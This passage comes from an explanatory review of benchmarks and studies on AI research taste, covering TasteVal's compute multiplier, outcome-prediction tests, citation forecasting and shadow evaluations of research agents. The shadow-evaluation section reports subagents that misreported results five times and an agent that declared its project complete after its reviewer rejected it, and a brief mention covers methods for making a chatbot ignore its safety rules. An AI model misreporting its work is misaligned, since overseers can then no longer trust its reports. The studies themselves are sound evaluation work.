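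*IdeaTaste* nevertheless argues that most unmatched proposals are weak ideas rather than missed opportunities. Reviewers rated their likelihood of success 26 points lower than that of unmatched human papers, while the gap between matched proposals and matched papers was 15 points. In overall rating, though, both groups of proposals trailed the papers by 11 points. The reviewers also suspected AI authorship in 86% of their reviews of AI proposals, against 39% for the human papers, so some of the lower marks may reflect a prejudice against AI writing. They were also predicting success, which experts do imperfectly. In earlier experiments that the paper cites, experts initially rated AI-written ideas higher than human ones, but this advantage shrank once people carried the ideas out.

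TASTE measures agreement with a small group of raters, and one researcher supplied about 40% of the labels. A filter had also favoured proposals similar to the human-written ones, so unusual proposals were less likely to reach the raters. Baig and colleagues believe the filter raised the proposals' quality but made them less novel.

Experts can agree for reasons that have little to do with a question's value. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) compares two imaginary projects on AI-driven news systems. One studies a widely used English-language system and already has data and early results. The other studies a system in a language with few speakers, and might spend its whole first year making the research possible. A panel can reasonably call the first more feasible, but if panels keep doing so, the small language stays neglected because it was neglected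 before. A model that learned to predict such a panel perfectly would reproduce this neglect.

TASTE shows little sign of that bias, since researchers tended to prefer the proposals that models rated as less tractable and more novel. But none of the three tests could identify a model with better judgment than the experts. If such a model favoured a valuable question that the whole field had overlooked, it would lose points in TASTE, might lose the comparison in SnyderBench, and would go unmatched in IdeaTaste. The tests are more informative about models well below expert level, because their disagreements with experts are more likely to come from poor choices than from inspired ones.

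On that reading, current models seem to be worse than good researchers at choosing questions, though how much worse is uncertain. There is also no clear sign that they are catching up. In SnyderBench, models' design scores jumped at the start of 2026, but their scores for choosing questions showed no similar jump. In TASTE, models released in the summer of 2026 did not clearly beat those from the previous autumn, but the error bars were 10 points, so the test could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

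## Designing experiments and learning from them

AI systems look much better at judgment once somebody else has chosen the question. The strongest evidence is TasteVal, in which models and human experts worked on the same research problems with the same computing budget. Every problem has a score, so Jaffe and Sherburn could compare them without relying on expert opinion or later publications. They tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, and the best, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, beat the experts.

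### Separating taste from coding

A model with good ideas could still do badly at research because its code kept failing. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore split the work between two roles. The Researcher, either a human expert or the model under test, decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, but may not write experiment code. The Coder, always Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, carries out each experiment and reports what happened.

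Strict rules stop the Coder from contributing its own judgment. It may not fill in important missing details, run extra experiments, explain results or suggest what to try next. One AI monitor rejects experiment descriptions that are too vague or that dictate the code, and another checks the Coder's reports for interpretation. The Coder is not told whether a person or a model wrote the request.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks private so that future models can't train on them. In an example they published, the Researcher picks 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion, taken from raw web pages in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small language model on the selection. The score depends on how well that model predicts clean text it hasn't seen, with every language counting equally. The pool has about 1.5 billion tokens of Mandarin but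 only 12 million of Zulu, and it is full of menus, cookie notices and spam.

A sensible first experiment gives each language an equal share of about 55 million tokens and filters nothing, which means repeating the Zulu text four to five times. This gives the Researcher a baseline. The next experiments might test whether stricter filtering helps, or whether so much repetition hurts.

Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a graphics processor widely used for AI, or after 120 hours of elapsed time. Time spent reading or thinking while the processor is idle counts only towards the 120 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best attempt at each task as the baseline, which is harder to beat than a typical expert's attempt.

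### The compute multiplier

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much computing time the expert and the model need to reach the same score:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{hours the expert needs to reach score } s}{\text{hours the model needs to reach score } s}$$

Here *s* is the best score that both of them reached. If the expert reaches *s* after 40 hours and the model after 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If a weaker model takes all 40 hours to reach a score that the expert passed after 4, its multiplier is 4/40 = 0.1.

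Before this test, *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) called research taste a multiplier on compute efficiency, because a model that picks the right experiments learns more from each one.

Comparing a model directly with an expert stops working well once the model passes the expert's best score, because the comparison measures only how quickly the model reached that score and ignores any further gains. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and convert the result into a multiplier against the experts. Suppose a third model has a multiplier of 0.5 against the experts and 0.4 against Opus 5.0. Opus 5.0 is then 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 times as efficient as the experts, so a new model with a multiplier of 1.6 against Opus 5.0 has a multiplier of 1.6 × 1.25 = 2 against the experts. The conversion rate varies up to ninefold between tasks, which is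 one reason the results have wide intervals.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69 to 2.33) | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
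| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |

The final score is the result after the full budget, on a scale where a naive solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1. In the standard setup, only Opus 5.5 has an interval for the compute multiplier that lies entirely above 1, so the other models may not have beaten the experts. A model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend across models more than any one figure. The difference in cost is much clearer. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average and an expert's run cost $9,123, most of it salary.

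### Faster progress in efficiency than in results

Between June 2023 and December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months. Since the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval: 1.7 to 5.0). Final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration.

Both can be true because research on a fixed problem has diminishing returns. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.70 after 5 hours, 0.90 after 15 and 1.00 after 40. The table shows the results for three models that each use their full 40 hours.

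| Model's final score | When the expert reached it | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 5 hours | 5/40 = 0.125 |
| 0.90 | 15 hours | 15/40 = 0.375 |
| 1.00 | 40 hours | 40/40 = 1 |

From the first model to the third, the final score rises by 43% but the multiplier rises eightfold, because the expert spent most of the budget gaining the last few points. In the real figures, the multiplier also rose about eightfold between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, while the final score rose by 63%.

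Opus 5.5's final results were about 14% better than an expert's, so the 2.3 multiplier does not mean that its research is 2.3 times as good. The multiplier is more useful than the 14% figure to a laboratory that is short of computing time and wants a known kind of improvement sooner. It is much weaker evidence of whether a model would find something that experts would miss however long they had.

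The three-month figure holds up fairly well under different methods of calculation. Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated it in several ways, such as comparing every model directly with the experts or leaving out the two newest models, and the typical estimate stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. The finding that final scores did not accelerate is less certain. The most likely date for a change in that trend was also the release of GPT-5.2, but the evidence for a change was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

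### Noise, repeats and unpromising runs

Even the models that matched the experts' scores were worse at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the runs Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it had less basis for telling a real improvement from luck.

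Fable 5.1 also rarely dropped an idea while the experiment was running. It cancelled an average of 0.6 experiments per run, usually because of a bug, while the experts cancelled 5.4. Part of the difference comes from how they organised the work. Experts usually changed one thing at a time and proposed about 49 experiments per run, whereas Fable 5.1 proposed about 24 and often packed several training runs into one. An experiment with several training runs is harder to cancel when only one of them looks bad.

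Other models have the opposite problem with repeats. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five models a simulated laboratory with 160,000 candidates, each a string of four letters. Each model had 60 measurements to find a good candidate, four in each of 15 rounds, and could use them on new candidates or ones it had already tested. Readings were off by about 7% on average, so a high reading could be due to a good candidate or to measurement error.

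In the main version of the test, simple scripted strategies used about 24% to 38% of their measurements for repeats. Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used between 75% and 94%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14% and often chose its winner based on a single measurement. GPT-6.1 Sol was closest to the scripts, at 44%. All five models finished with a worse candidate than a script that mostly tried small changes to its current best.

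The models that repeated measurements most seem to have run out of new candidates to try. They weren't repeating to guard against noise, since they still spent between half and nearly all of their measurements on repeats when Karim and Keon made every reading exact. On one set of real protein data, DeepSeek V3.1 tested an average of only 2.4 different candidates per campaign. A list of untried candidates reduced repeats for all three models, while a tidy summary of earlier readings had little effect.

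This may explain why models in TasteVal behave so differently. They can search the web, and machine learning has a large stock of published techniques, so they nearly always have something new to try. The difference between the two tests could also come from the models or the tools, because Karim and Keon tested mostly older models in a minimal setup without tools.

Repeating a measurement isn't always good judgment. On Karim and Keon's two sets of protein data, the best script used at most 1% of its measurements on repeats. TasteVal's scores also have little noise by design, so skipping repeats there may do a model very little harm. The strongest models in TasteVal were among the best at choosing which of their own solutions to submit. Skipping repeats could do much more harm in research with noisier results.

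The habit may also be fairly easy to change. In one variant, Jaffe and Sherburn did not let Opus 5.0 sit idle until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model began to predict results in numbers before seeing them and to write down conditions for stopping an experiment. Its cancellations rose from 1.3 to 3.4 per run. Its compute efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the interval runs from a 14% loss to a 118% gain.

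### Recombining known ideas

Jaffe and Sherburn also asked whether the models won with new ideas or with careful use of old ones. They had another model, Fable 5.0, search the literature for each of the 540 solutions that 18 models had chosen as their final entries, then sort the solutions into four classes. They did the same with the experts' final entries.

| Class | Meaning | Experts' entries | Models' entries |
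|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | An existing recipe, perhaps with adjusted settings | 20% | The majority in runs with a multiplier below 0.5 |
| Composed | A new combination of published parts | 72% | The majority in runs with a multiplier of 0.5 or more |
| Modified | At least one borrowed part has a changed structure | 8% | At most 1 in 30 per model before GPT-5.6 Sol, more common since |
| Invented | At least one part has no precedent in the literature | 0% | None of 540 |

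They then checked about 1,600 more experiments from the models' best runs, including failed and rejected ones, and again found no inventions.

The zero for models is weak evidence that AI lacks an important part of taste, because the experts didn't invent anything either, and 8% of their entries is only about two solutions. Forty hours on one processor probably favours combining methods that already work, whether a person or a model is choosing them. The labels show that neither side needed invention to do well on these tasks, so we can't tell from them which side would be better at it when a problem requires it.

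### Hiding the score

To see how much the models depended on a visible score, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks with a hidden score. They told the Researcher that the score existed but not how it worked, and gave it no validation data, so it had to invent its own measure of progress.

| Model | Multiplier with the score visible | Multiplier with the score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
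| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |

Hiding the score roughly halved the multiplier for both models. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the interval for Opus 5.0 runs from a loss of about four-fifths of its multiplier to no loss. The experts used for comparison could see the score and would probably have been slower without it, so the hidden-score figures are a lower bound on how the models would compare with experts who couldn't see it either.

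How the two models handled the missing score is perhaps more informative than the size of the drop. Opus 5.0 often searched for public datasets that resembled what it thought the hidden test contained. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, which was often a poor guide to the real score. Choosing what to measure is part of designing an experiment, and the newer model was noticeably better at it.

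### Whether this counts as taste

TasteVal doesn't test the choice of research problem, which is an obvious objection to its name. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that if this skill improves more slowly than the ones TasteVal tests, their trend overstates how fast taste as a whole is improving.

A more awkward objection is that the test may reward optimisation more than insight. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute progress on their tasks mainly to better tuning and moderately difficult adaptation of known methods, and they think the trend could slow if further gains require deeper ideas. This is a good reason not to treat the result as a measure of scientific creativity, but a weaker reason to deny that the models have experimental taste, because the experts also mostly combined known methods and still differed widely in how well they did it.

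Thinking time, which the test doesn't count, also complicates the comparison. Opus 5.0's multiplier was 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum, so the measure depends partly on how much a model thinks between experiments. The experts' thinking time wasn't counted either, and the median expert worked for 67 hours. An expert who had several weeks to plan the same 40 hours of computing might do better, but the test can't show by how much.

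The separate Coder seems to matter less than one might expect. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs itself, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it had to work through the Coder. Working alone, it did about three times as many training runs but scored its work half as often, and was slightly more likely to chase random variation in the validation score.

The tasks are also simpler to run than research on the largest models, which uses far more computing and involves many experiments at once. Every task fits on one processor, most solutions take under ten minutes to score, and nobody has to coordinate with other researchers. These differences probably inflate the models' results. But the results may also understate what the models can do, because Jaffe and Sherburn made little effort to get the best out of each one and spent about a thirtieth as much on an Opus 5.5 run as on an expert's.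 They also suspect that AI companies have not yet trained directly for experimental taste, so the trend may be a by-product of general improvement.

### What the trend would do to forecasts

Earlier forecasts of AI progress that included taste relied on expert guesses about how fast it improves. Jaffe and Sherburn used their own measurement to replace such a guess in the AI Futures Model and to add taste to an economic model that had left it out. They call the results naive extrapolations. Both calculations tie taste to general capability, as measured by an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Since GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on that index.

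In the economic model, adding taste lets AI keep speeding up its own development under most of the model's plausible settings, provided that AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, the result holds for only the upper half of the plausible range for one key setting, and it fails completely once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. So if people have to keep choosing the problems, the efficiency gains in TasteVal may not be enough for progress to sustain itself.

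In the AI Futures Model, a taste-only singularity occurs when better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. Daniel Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026 implied that taste doubles about every 8 points on the index. Replacing 8 with the new figure of 4.6 raised the share of simulations with such a singularity from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from mid-2030 to late 2028.

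These numbers hold only if the recent trend continues and carries over from small, cleanly scored tasks to research at the largest AI companies, and if Kokotajlo's other settings are right. The measurement also doesn't rule out the original forecast, because the 95% interval around 4.6 runs from 3.1 to 8.8, which includes Kokotajlo's figure of about 8.

The substitution also assumes that the unmeasured parts of taste, including problem selection, improve as fast as experimental taste. This is the hardest assumption to accept, because the models' design scores in SnyderBench jumped in early 2026 but their scores for choosing questions did not.

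## Predicting results and which findings will matter

Good predictions save computing time. In TasteVal, for example, skipping a four-hour run with an obvious result frees a tenth of the 40-hour budget. Prediction is also one of the easier parts of research judgment to test, because a tester can hide the result of a completed experiment and ask for a forecast.

### Which of two AI ideas works better

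In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked which of two methods would do better at a given goal, such as getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. Both methods in a pair came from the same conference paper, because results in different papers may reflect different settings. A language model summarised each method without its results. For the rival method, it used the original paper, since authors often describe competitors briefly and sometimes unfairly. The winner was the method that did better on more benchmarks. Students then checked the test pairs against the papers, and four rounds of cross-checking reduced the rate of wrong labels from 11% to 2.5%.

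OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got about half of the 1,585 test pairs right with no special training. After fine-tuning (extra training) on 6,000 earlier pairs, and with an agent searching older papers, it got 77% right. Fine-tuning the model on its own written reasoning didn't help, so the version that scored 77% gives a verdict without reasons.

Wen and colleagues describe the untrained result as random guessing, which may be slightly harsh. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right idea in both orderings of the pair, and a coin tossed separately for each ordering would do that only 25% of the time.

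They also gave 45 difficult pairs to 25 researchers who knew the topics. Five researchers judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each.

| Who predicted | Accuracy | Pairs right out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 48.9% | 22 |
| Best expert on each topic | 60.0% | 27 |
| Fine-tuned system | 64.4% | 29 |

The experts as a group did no better than chance. The size of the system's advantage over them is less certain, because it beat the majority vote by only seven pairs and the best experts by two. The best experts' score is inflated, though, because Wen and colleagues picked those experts by their scores on the same pairs.

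One test used 35 unpublished ideas from an earlier study, half of them AI-generated, so the answers could not have leaked. Researchers had carried out each idea, taking 103 hours on average. The system had to predict whether each idea beat its baseline, and it was right on 21 of the 33 that didn't tie, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. Always predicting that the baseline would win might also have scored well, if most of the new ideas failed.

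A model could also succeed by learning the surface features of winning ideas. In published papers, for instance, the proposed method is usually newer than the one it is compared with, and it usually wins. Wen and colleagues found that their system's accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer, and that adding the names of famous laboratories to losing ideas had little effect on its predictions. They then had a language model propose other possible shortcuts, such as favouring heavy mathematics, and tested 289 of them. The system averaged 81.3% accuracy on pairs where the shortcut pointed to the right answer and 68.5% where it pointed to the wrong one. It probably favours complex or specialised ideas somewhat, but it keeps most of its accuracy when that preference is misleading.

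*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar score from much smaller models, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its 11,488 pairs come from leaderboards, which are public rankings of methods on a benchmark. Chance was again 25%. Fine-tuning raised one small model's score from 20% to 77.1%, while GPT-5 scored 61.1% without fine-tuning.

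That headline score is less well protected than Wen and colleagues'. No idea appeared in both the training and test pairs, but both sets cover the same years, so the models could have read the results long before the test. Leaderboards also compare methods from different papers. On 705 newer pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, every model scored below 50%, which is still well above chance. On Wen and colleagues' test pairs, the best small model reached 67.5%. That model often justified its choices by calling an idea more recent, even when the descriptions had no dates.

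### Predicting a score

Picking the winner of a pair doesn't require a model to know how large an improvement will be. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this harder skill on 1,173 experiments that models and experts had proposed during TasteVal. The model reads the task, the new experiment, and the earlier experiments in the same run with their scores. It then predicts the new score, and its error is

$$\frac{|\text{predicted score} - \text{actual score}|}{\text{average change between earlier scores in that run}}$$

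with a cap of 2. If scores had been moving by 0.04 from one experiment to the next, a prediction that missed by 0.02 would have an error of 0.5.

Always predicting the previous score gives an average error of 0.608. Even a perfect forecaster would make some error, because the same experiment gives slightly different scores each time. Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that this minimum error is at least 0.211. Models have closed about half of the gap between 0.608 and 0.211, which implies an error of around 0.41. They are probably a little closer to the true minimum, because the estimate doesn't account for the different ways the Coder might implement the same description.

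Models have improved slowly at forecasting scores. Their error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and on that trend they would close 90% of the gap in late 2030. Over the past year, the compute multiplier in TasteVal has doubled every three months. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but models seem to have become much more efficient at experimenting without improving as much at forecasting scores.

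### Forecasts in other sciences

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) made an early claim that AI predicts results better than scientists. They built BrainBench from recent journal abstracts, each paired with a copy whose findings had been altered. Models picked the real abstract 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. The researchers measured how surprising each version was to the model and counted the less surprising one as its choice, instead of asking it to answer in words.

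Later work has made this result look less impressive. Wen and colleagues call the task easy because a fine-tuned model with only 7 billion parameters gets more than 80%. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on backwards text also excelled at BrainBench, so a high score doesn't require reading like a neuroscientist. But the models did much worse when they saw only the altered results without the background and methods, so they weren't just spotting odd sentences.

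The models' lead mostly disappears on a test that requires more than choosing between two abstracts. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used 405 questions, some requiring a number or a written answer, about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models scored between 14% and 26%, and experts scored about 20%.

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024 working paper) used GPT-4 to simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, where 1 would be perfect, and the predictions were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions.

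The study has since appeared in *Nature*. Bickley, an academic at Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4's estimates were about twice as large as the real effects, an error that a correlation may not show. The error matters little for ranking treatments but a lot for planning a study, because detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many participants. Combining the model's forecasts with people's was more accurate than either alone.

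*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) extended the approach to 276 economics experiments in real-world settings and reported 78% accuracy. The models had more difficulty with experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Training on past results helps, as it does with AI research. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues) used 210 earlier experiments to improve predictions for studies the model had never seen.

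In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated groups discussing foreign-policy decisions. The simulations matched the direction of the human result in five of six comparisons, and Zhu and colleagues suggest using them to choose which treatments to test on people. Six comparisons are weak evidence for that use, especially since they involve three well-known biases whose direction a researcher could have guessed.

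### Ruling out remembered answers

A model that has read a paper can "predict" its result from memory. Each study guarded against this differently.

| Study | Protection | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | At least one idea in each test pair is newer than GPT-4.1's training data | Only the 33 unpublished comparisons rule out leaks completely |
| Mule and colleagues | A separate set of newer pairs | The 77.1% score comes from the older pairs |
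| Jaffe and Sherburn | Private tasks and new experiments | Very little |
| Luo and colleagues | Checks for memorised text and for better scores on older papers | The text check may miss a paper the model read once |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Only studies published after March 2025 | Leaks would raise the scores, which are low anyway |
| Hewitt and colleagues | A separate score for unpublished studies, with a correlation of 0.90 | The model may have read about similar experiments |

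Luo and colleagues tested for memorisation by looking for passages that a model predicts easily but a compression program can't shrink much. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern and BrainBench didn't. But for models whose training data is public, passages inside and outside that data also gave much the same results, so the test can't reliably show whether a model was trained on a passage. Publication dates are better evidence against leakage. Models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on papers from later that year, although the earlier papers had had more time to enter the training data.

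### Which findings will matter

A model could predict results perfectly and still waste its time on findings nobody needs. TastyBench therefore tested whether models could tell which papers would gain citations fastest. Its developers began with 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, all with at least 20 citations, and kept 38 that improved the training algorithm for mathematics, coding or reasoning. For each paper they fitted a straight line to its citations over time:

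$$C(t) = a + bt$$

Here $C(t)$ is the number of citations after $t$ months, and the slope $b$ is the paper's citation speed. Models compared the papers' core ideas in pairs, and the developers turned these comparisons into a ranking.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about as badly as weaker open models, whichever prompt they received. Longer summaries of the methods barely helped. When Gemini could read the papers' full introductions and methods, its ranking correlated at 0.525 with the real one, but those sections often discuss the results. No people took the test, so it doesn't show whether the models were worse than researchers.

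Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, got far better scores. They trained models on about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. Their best model picked the more-cited paper in 83.1% of pairs from 2025, which were published later than the papers it was trained on. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without this training, though it may have known how well some of those older papers had done. Newer models probably explain part of the improvement over TastyBench, but the task was also easier, because the models had to tell a highly cited paper from a neglected one rather than rank 38 fairly successful papers on one narrow topic.

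Even a perfect citation forecaster might judge poorly which findings matter. TastyBench's developers acknowledge that citation speed favours methods that other researchers can adopt quickly, and Tong and colleagues note that some important papers attract few citations at first. A careful negative result might save several teams months of work without any of them citing it.

Tong and colleagues' model also predicted peer-review scores (88.5%) and online attention (86.3%). The researchers take this as evidence of a general sense of scientific value, but a good sense of what attracts attention would produce the same pattern. The gains from training remained when both papers in a pair had links to the same researcher, so they don't come only from a preference for famous authors.

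### From predicting to choosing

The most useful experiment is often one whose result a good forecaster can't foresee. For an experiment with two possible outcomes, one of which has probability $p$, the information a researcher can expect from running it is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

measured in bits. At 50% confidence the experiment is worth 1 bit, and at 95% it is worth about 0.29. So a researcher needs to know how far to trust each prediction as well as what to predict. The researcher also has to judge whether the answer matters, since a coin toss is worth a full bit too.

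Sehwag and colleagues found that experts were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they considered unpredictable without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. Models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated the outcome. An expert with the same overall accuracy as a model could therefore skip some experiments safely, while the model's ratings wouldn't show which ones to skip. The models' result may partly reflect how they reported confidence. In BrainBench, where confidence came from the models' internal measure of surprise, models were more accurate when more confident.

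Imperfect predictions can help a team with too many ideas to test. Suppose 10 of 100 ideas would work, and a filter classifies each idea correctly 77% of the time. It would keep about 8 of the good ideas and 21 of the bad ones, so the team would run about 29 experiments instead of 100 and lose about 2 good ideas. That is worthwhile if the good ideas are equally valuable, but not if the filter tends to reject the unusual idea that would have mattered most.

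Such a filter also needs a supply of good ideas. Tong and colleagues used rewards from their citation model to train a second model to propose ideas. Three other language models chose its proposals over the untrained version's 81.5% of the time. But the figure was already 73% when the rewards came from an ordinary model, and nobody ran experiments to test whether the chosen ideas worked. Mule and colleagues also suggest using their model to shortlist ideas, but acknowledge that they haven't yet measured how much it would help.

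## Abandoning failed approaches and reporting results accurately

Forecasting can save a researcher from some bad experiments, but many approaches look sensible until the results come in. The researcher then has to notice that something is wrong, decide how much of the plan to change, and claim no more than the evidence shows.

How much to change depends on what went wrong. In the lie-detector example, if the training program crashes, the team has to fix the code. If the detector works only on familiar topics, the team may need more varied data. If several well-designed detectors fail on several models, the team may need to change direction, such as by looking for lies in a model's behaviour instead of its internal activity. Researchers sometimes spend months repairing a hopeless design, or drop a good idea after one test that was too small to detect an effect.

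### Two shadow evaluations

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested this skill in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026, revised August). They used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. The agents therefore couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had already spent months on the same questions.

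The first question was whether developers can measure, adjust and combine a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters. The second was how to build a detector that warns when a certain type of model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. The detector had to use a distinctive feature of that type of model.

Each agent ran Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. It had $3,000 of model credit, rented graphics processors, web access and six days to work, including a 24-hour extension. It could start subagents and send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. Besides extending the deadline, the team fixed a software bug and asked for a more readable rewrite.

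Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors, but the agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault themselves. The original authors still rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personality traits | Accuracy detector |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
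| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

The same model had roughly matched the best experts' final scores in TasteVal, where it had a fixed problem and a number to improve. Here it had to decide what would count as a good answer.

### Five ways the agents went wrong

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* identifies five kinds of failure, based on more than a hundred hours spent studying the agents' logs.

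The agents misjudged how much evidence a good paper needs. The detector agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". Both agents also relied heavily on small, synthetic or hand-picked data.

The agents responded to problems without much creativity. Their first ideas resembled the original authors' early approaches, but as each idea failed, they moved to a less ambitious one. They responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats. For example, the personality agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait partly by counting words typical of it. Its AI reviewer questioned the word lists, but the agent kept the measure in the final paper. David Africa, an author of the original paper, later called the measure potentially circular.

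They also failed to change direction. Both had dropped their most ambitious targets within ten hours. Within 14 hours, the detector agent had rejected all six approaches it considered. It then stuck to a negative result with more than 100 hours left. It could have given the question to a subagent with no record of the failed attempts, but the agents rarely used subagents to start fresh.

Both agents managed their resources badly. Each left more than half of its model credit unspent. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again.

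Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent also had one paid credit for the best outside reviewing tool, but only one agent used it.

The agents gave up too quickly on promising ideas, then held on too long to whatever was left. These two failures made each other worse. The agents started with their most ambitious idea and worked downwards, so each hasty rejection left them with something less interesting. Telling an agent only to persist, or only to give up sooner, would therefore address just half of the problem.

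The agents reported their results more accurately than they interpreted them. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the papers, though seven of eleven collaborators had expected selective reporting. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. The personality agent compared its method fairly with a rival method, and the result overturned its own headline claim. In the detector paper, however, the agent drew a general conclusion that its experiments didn't support.

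### How far to trust the result

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Each grader had also already answered the question in a particular way, and may have marked the agents down for taking a different route. Africa, for example, noted that the agent's paper missed the point of the original paper, which the agent had never seen. But the more serious objections, such as generalising from a few failed signals, would count against any paper.

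The task may have encouraged weak negative results, since the agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had failed to answer the question. No human researcher attempted either question under the same limits, and the original research took much longer and used far more computing time.

The scaffold is another possible cause. A bug forced it to reset the detector agent's session 14 times and the personality agent's five times, and each reset erased part of the agent's working memory. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the two papers were similarly poor, but two runs on different questions can't rule out an effect. Cong Lu, who helped create the AI Scientist, told *Nature* that a more constraining scaffold would easily fix some of the problems (*AI isn't ready to research itself*, 2026).

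To check this, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Whenever the agent stopped early, the new setup had another model review the paper and then restarted the agent. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses and began to test one at a larger scale only when little remained. It used a real dataset in which conditions had changed, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied mostly on artificial changes. The experiments were still too small, and the paper made no new contribution.

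The repeat shows that the scaffold affects when an agent stops. It also makes OpenClaw less likely to be the sole cause of the weak research, although the repeat covers only one question. Kirgis and colleagues plan to evaluate newer models, which may do better.

Some of the study's main researchers disclose that they are well-known sceptics about runaway AI progress, while several of their coauthors are more optimistic. Sayash Kapoor, one of the study's leaders, told *Nature* that they had not tested research taste, by which Kapoor meant choosing the question. Broader definitions of taste include other skills, and the study tested most of those.

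### Claims that the files don't support

The accurate reporting in the shadow evaluations is unusual. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three agents wrote 117 computer-science papers in a setup called ResearchArena. The agents chose their own ideas within 13 fields and ran the experiments. None of the papers was good enough for a leading conference.

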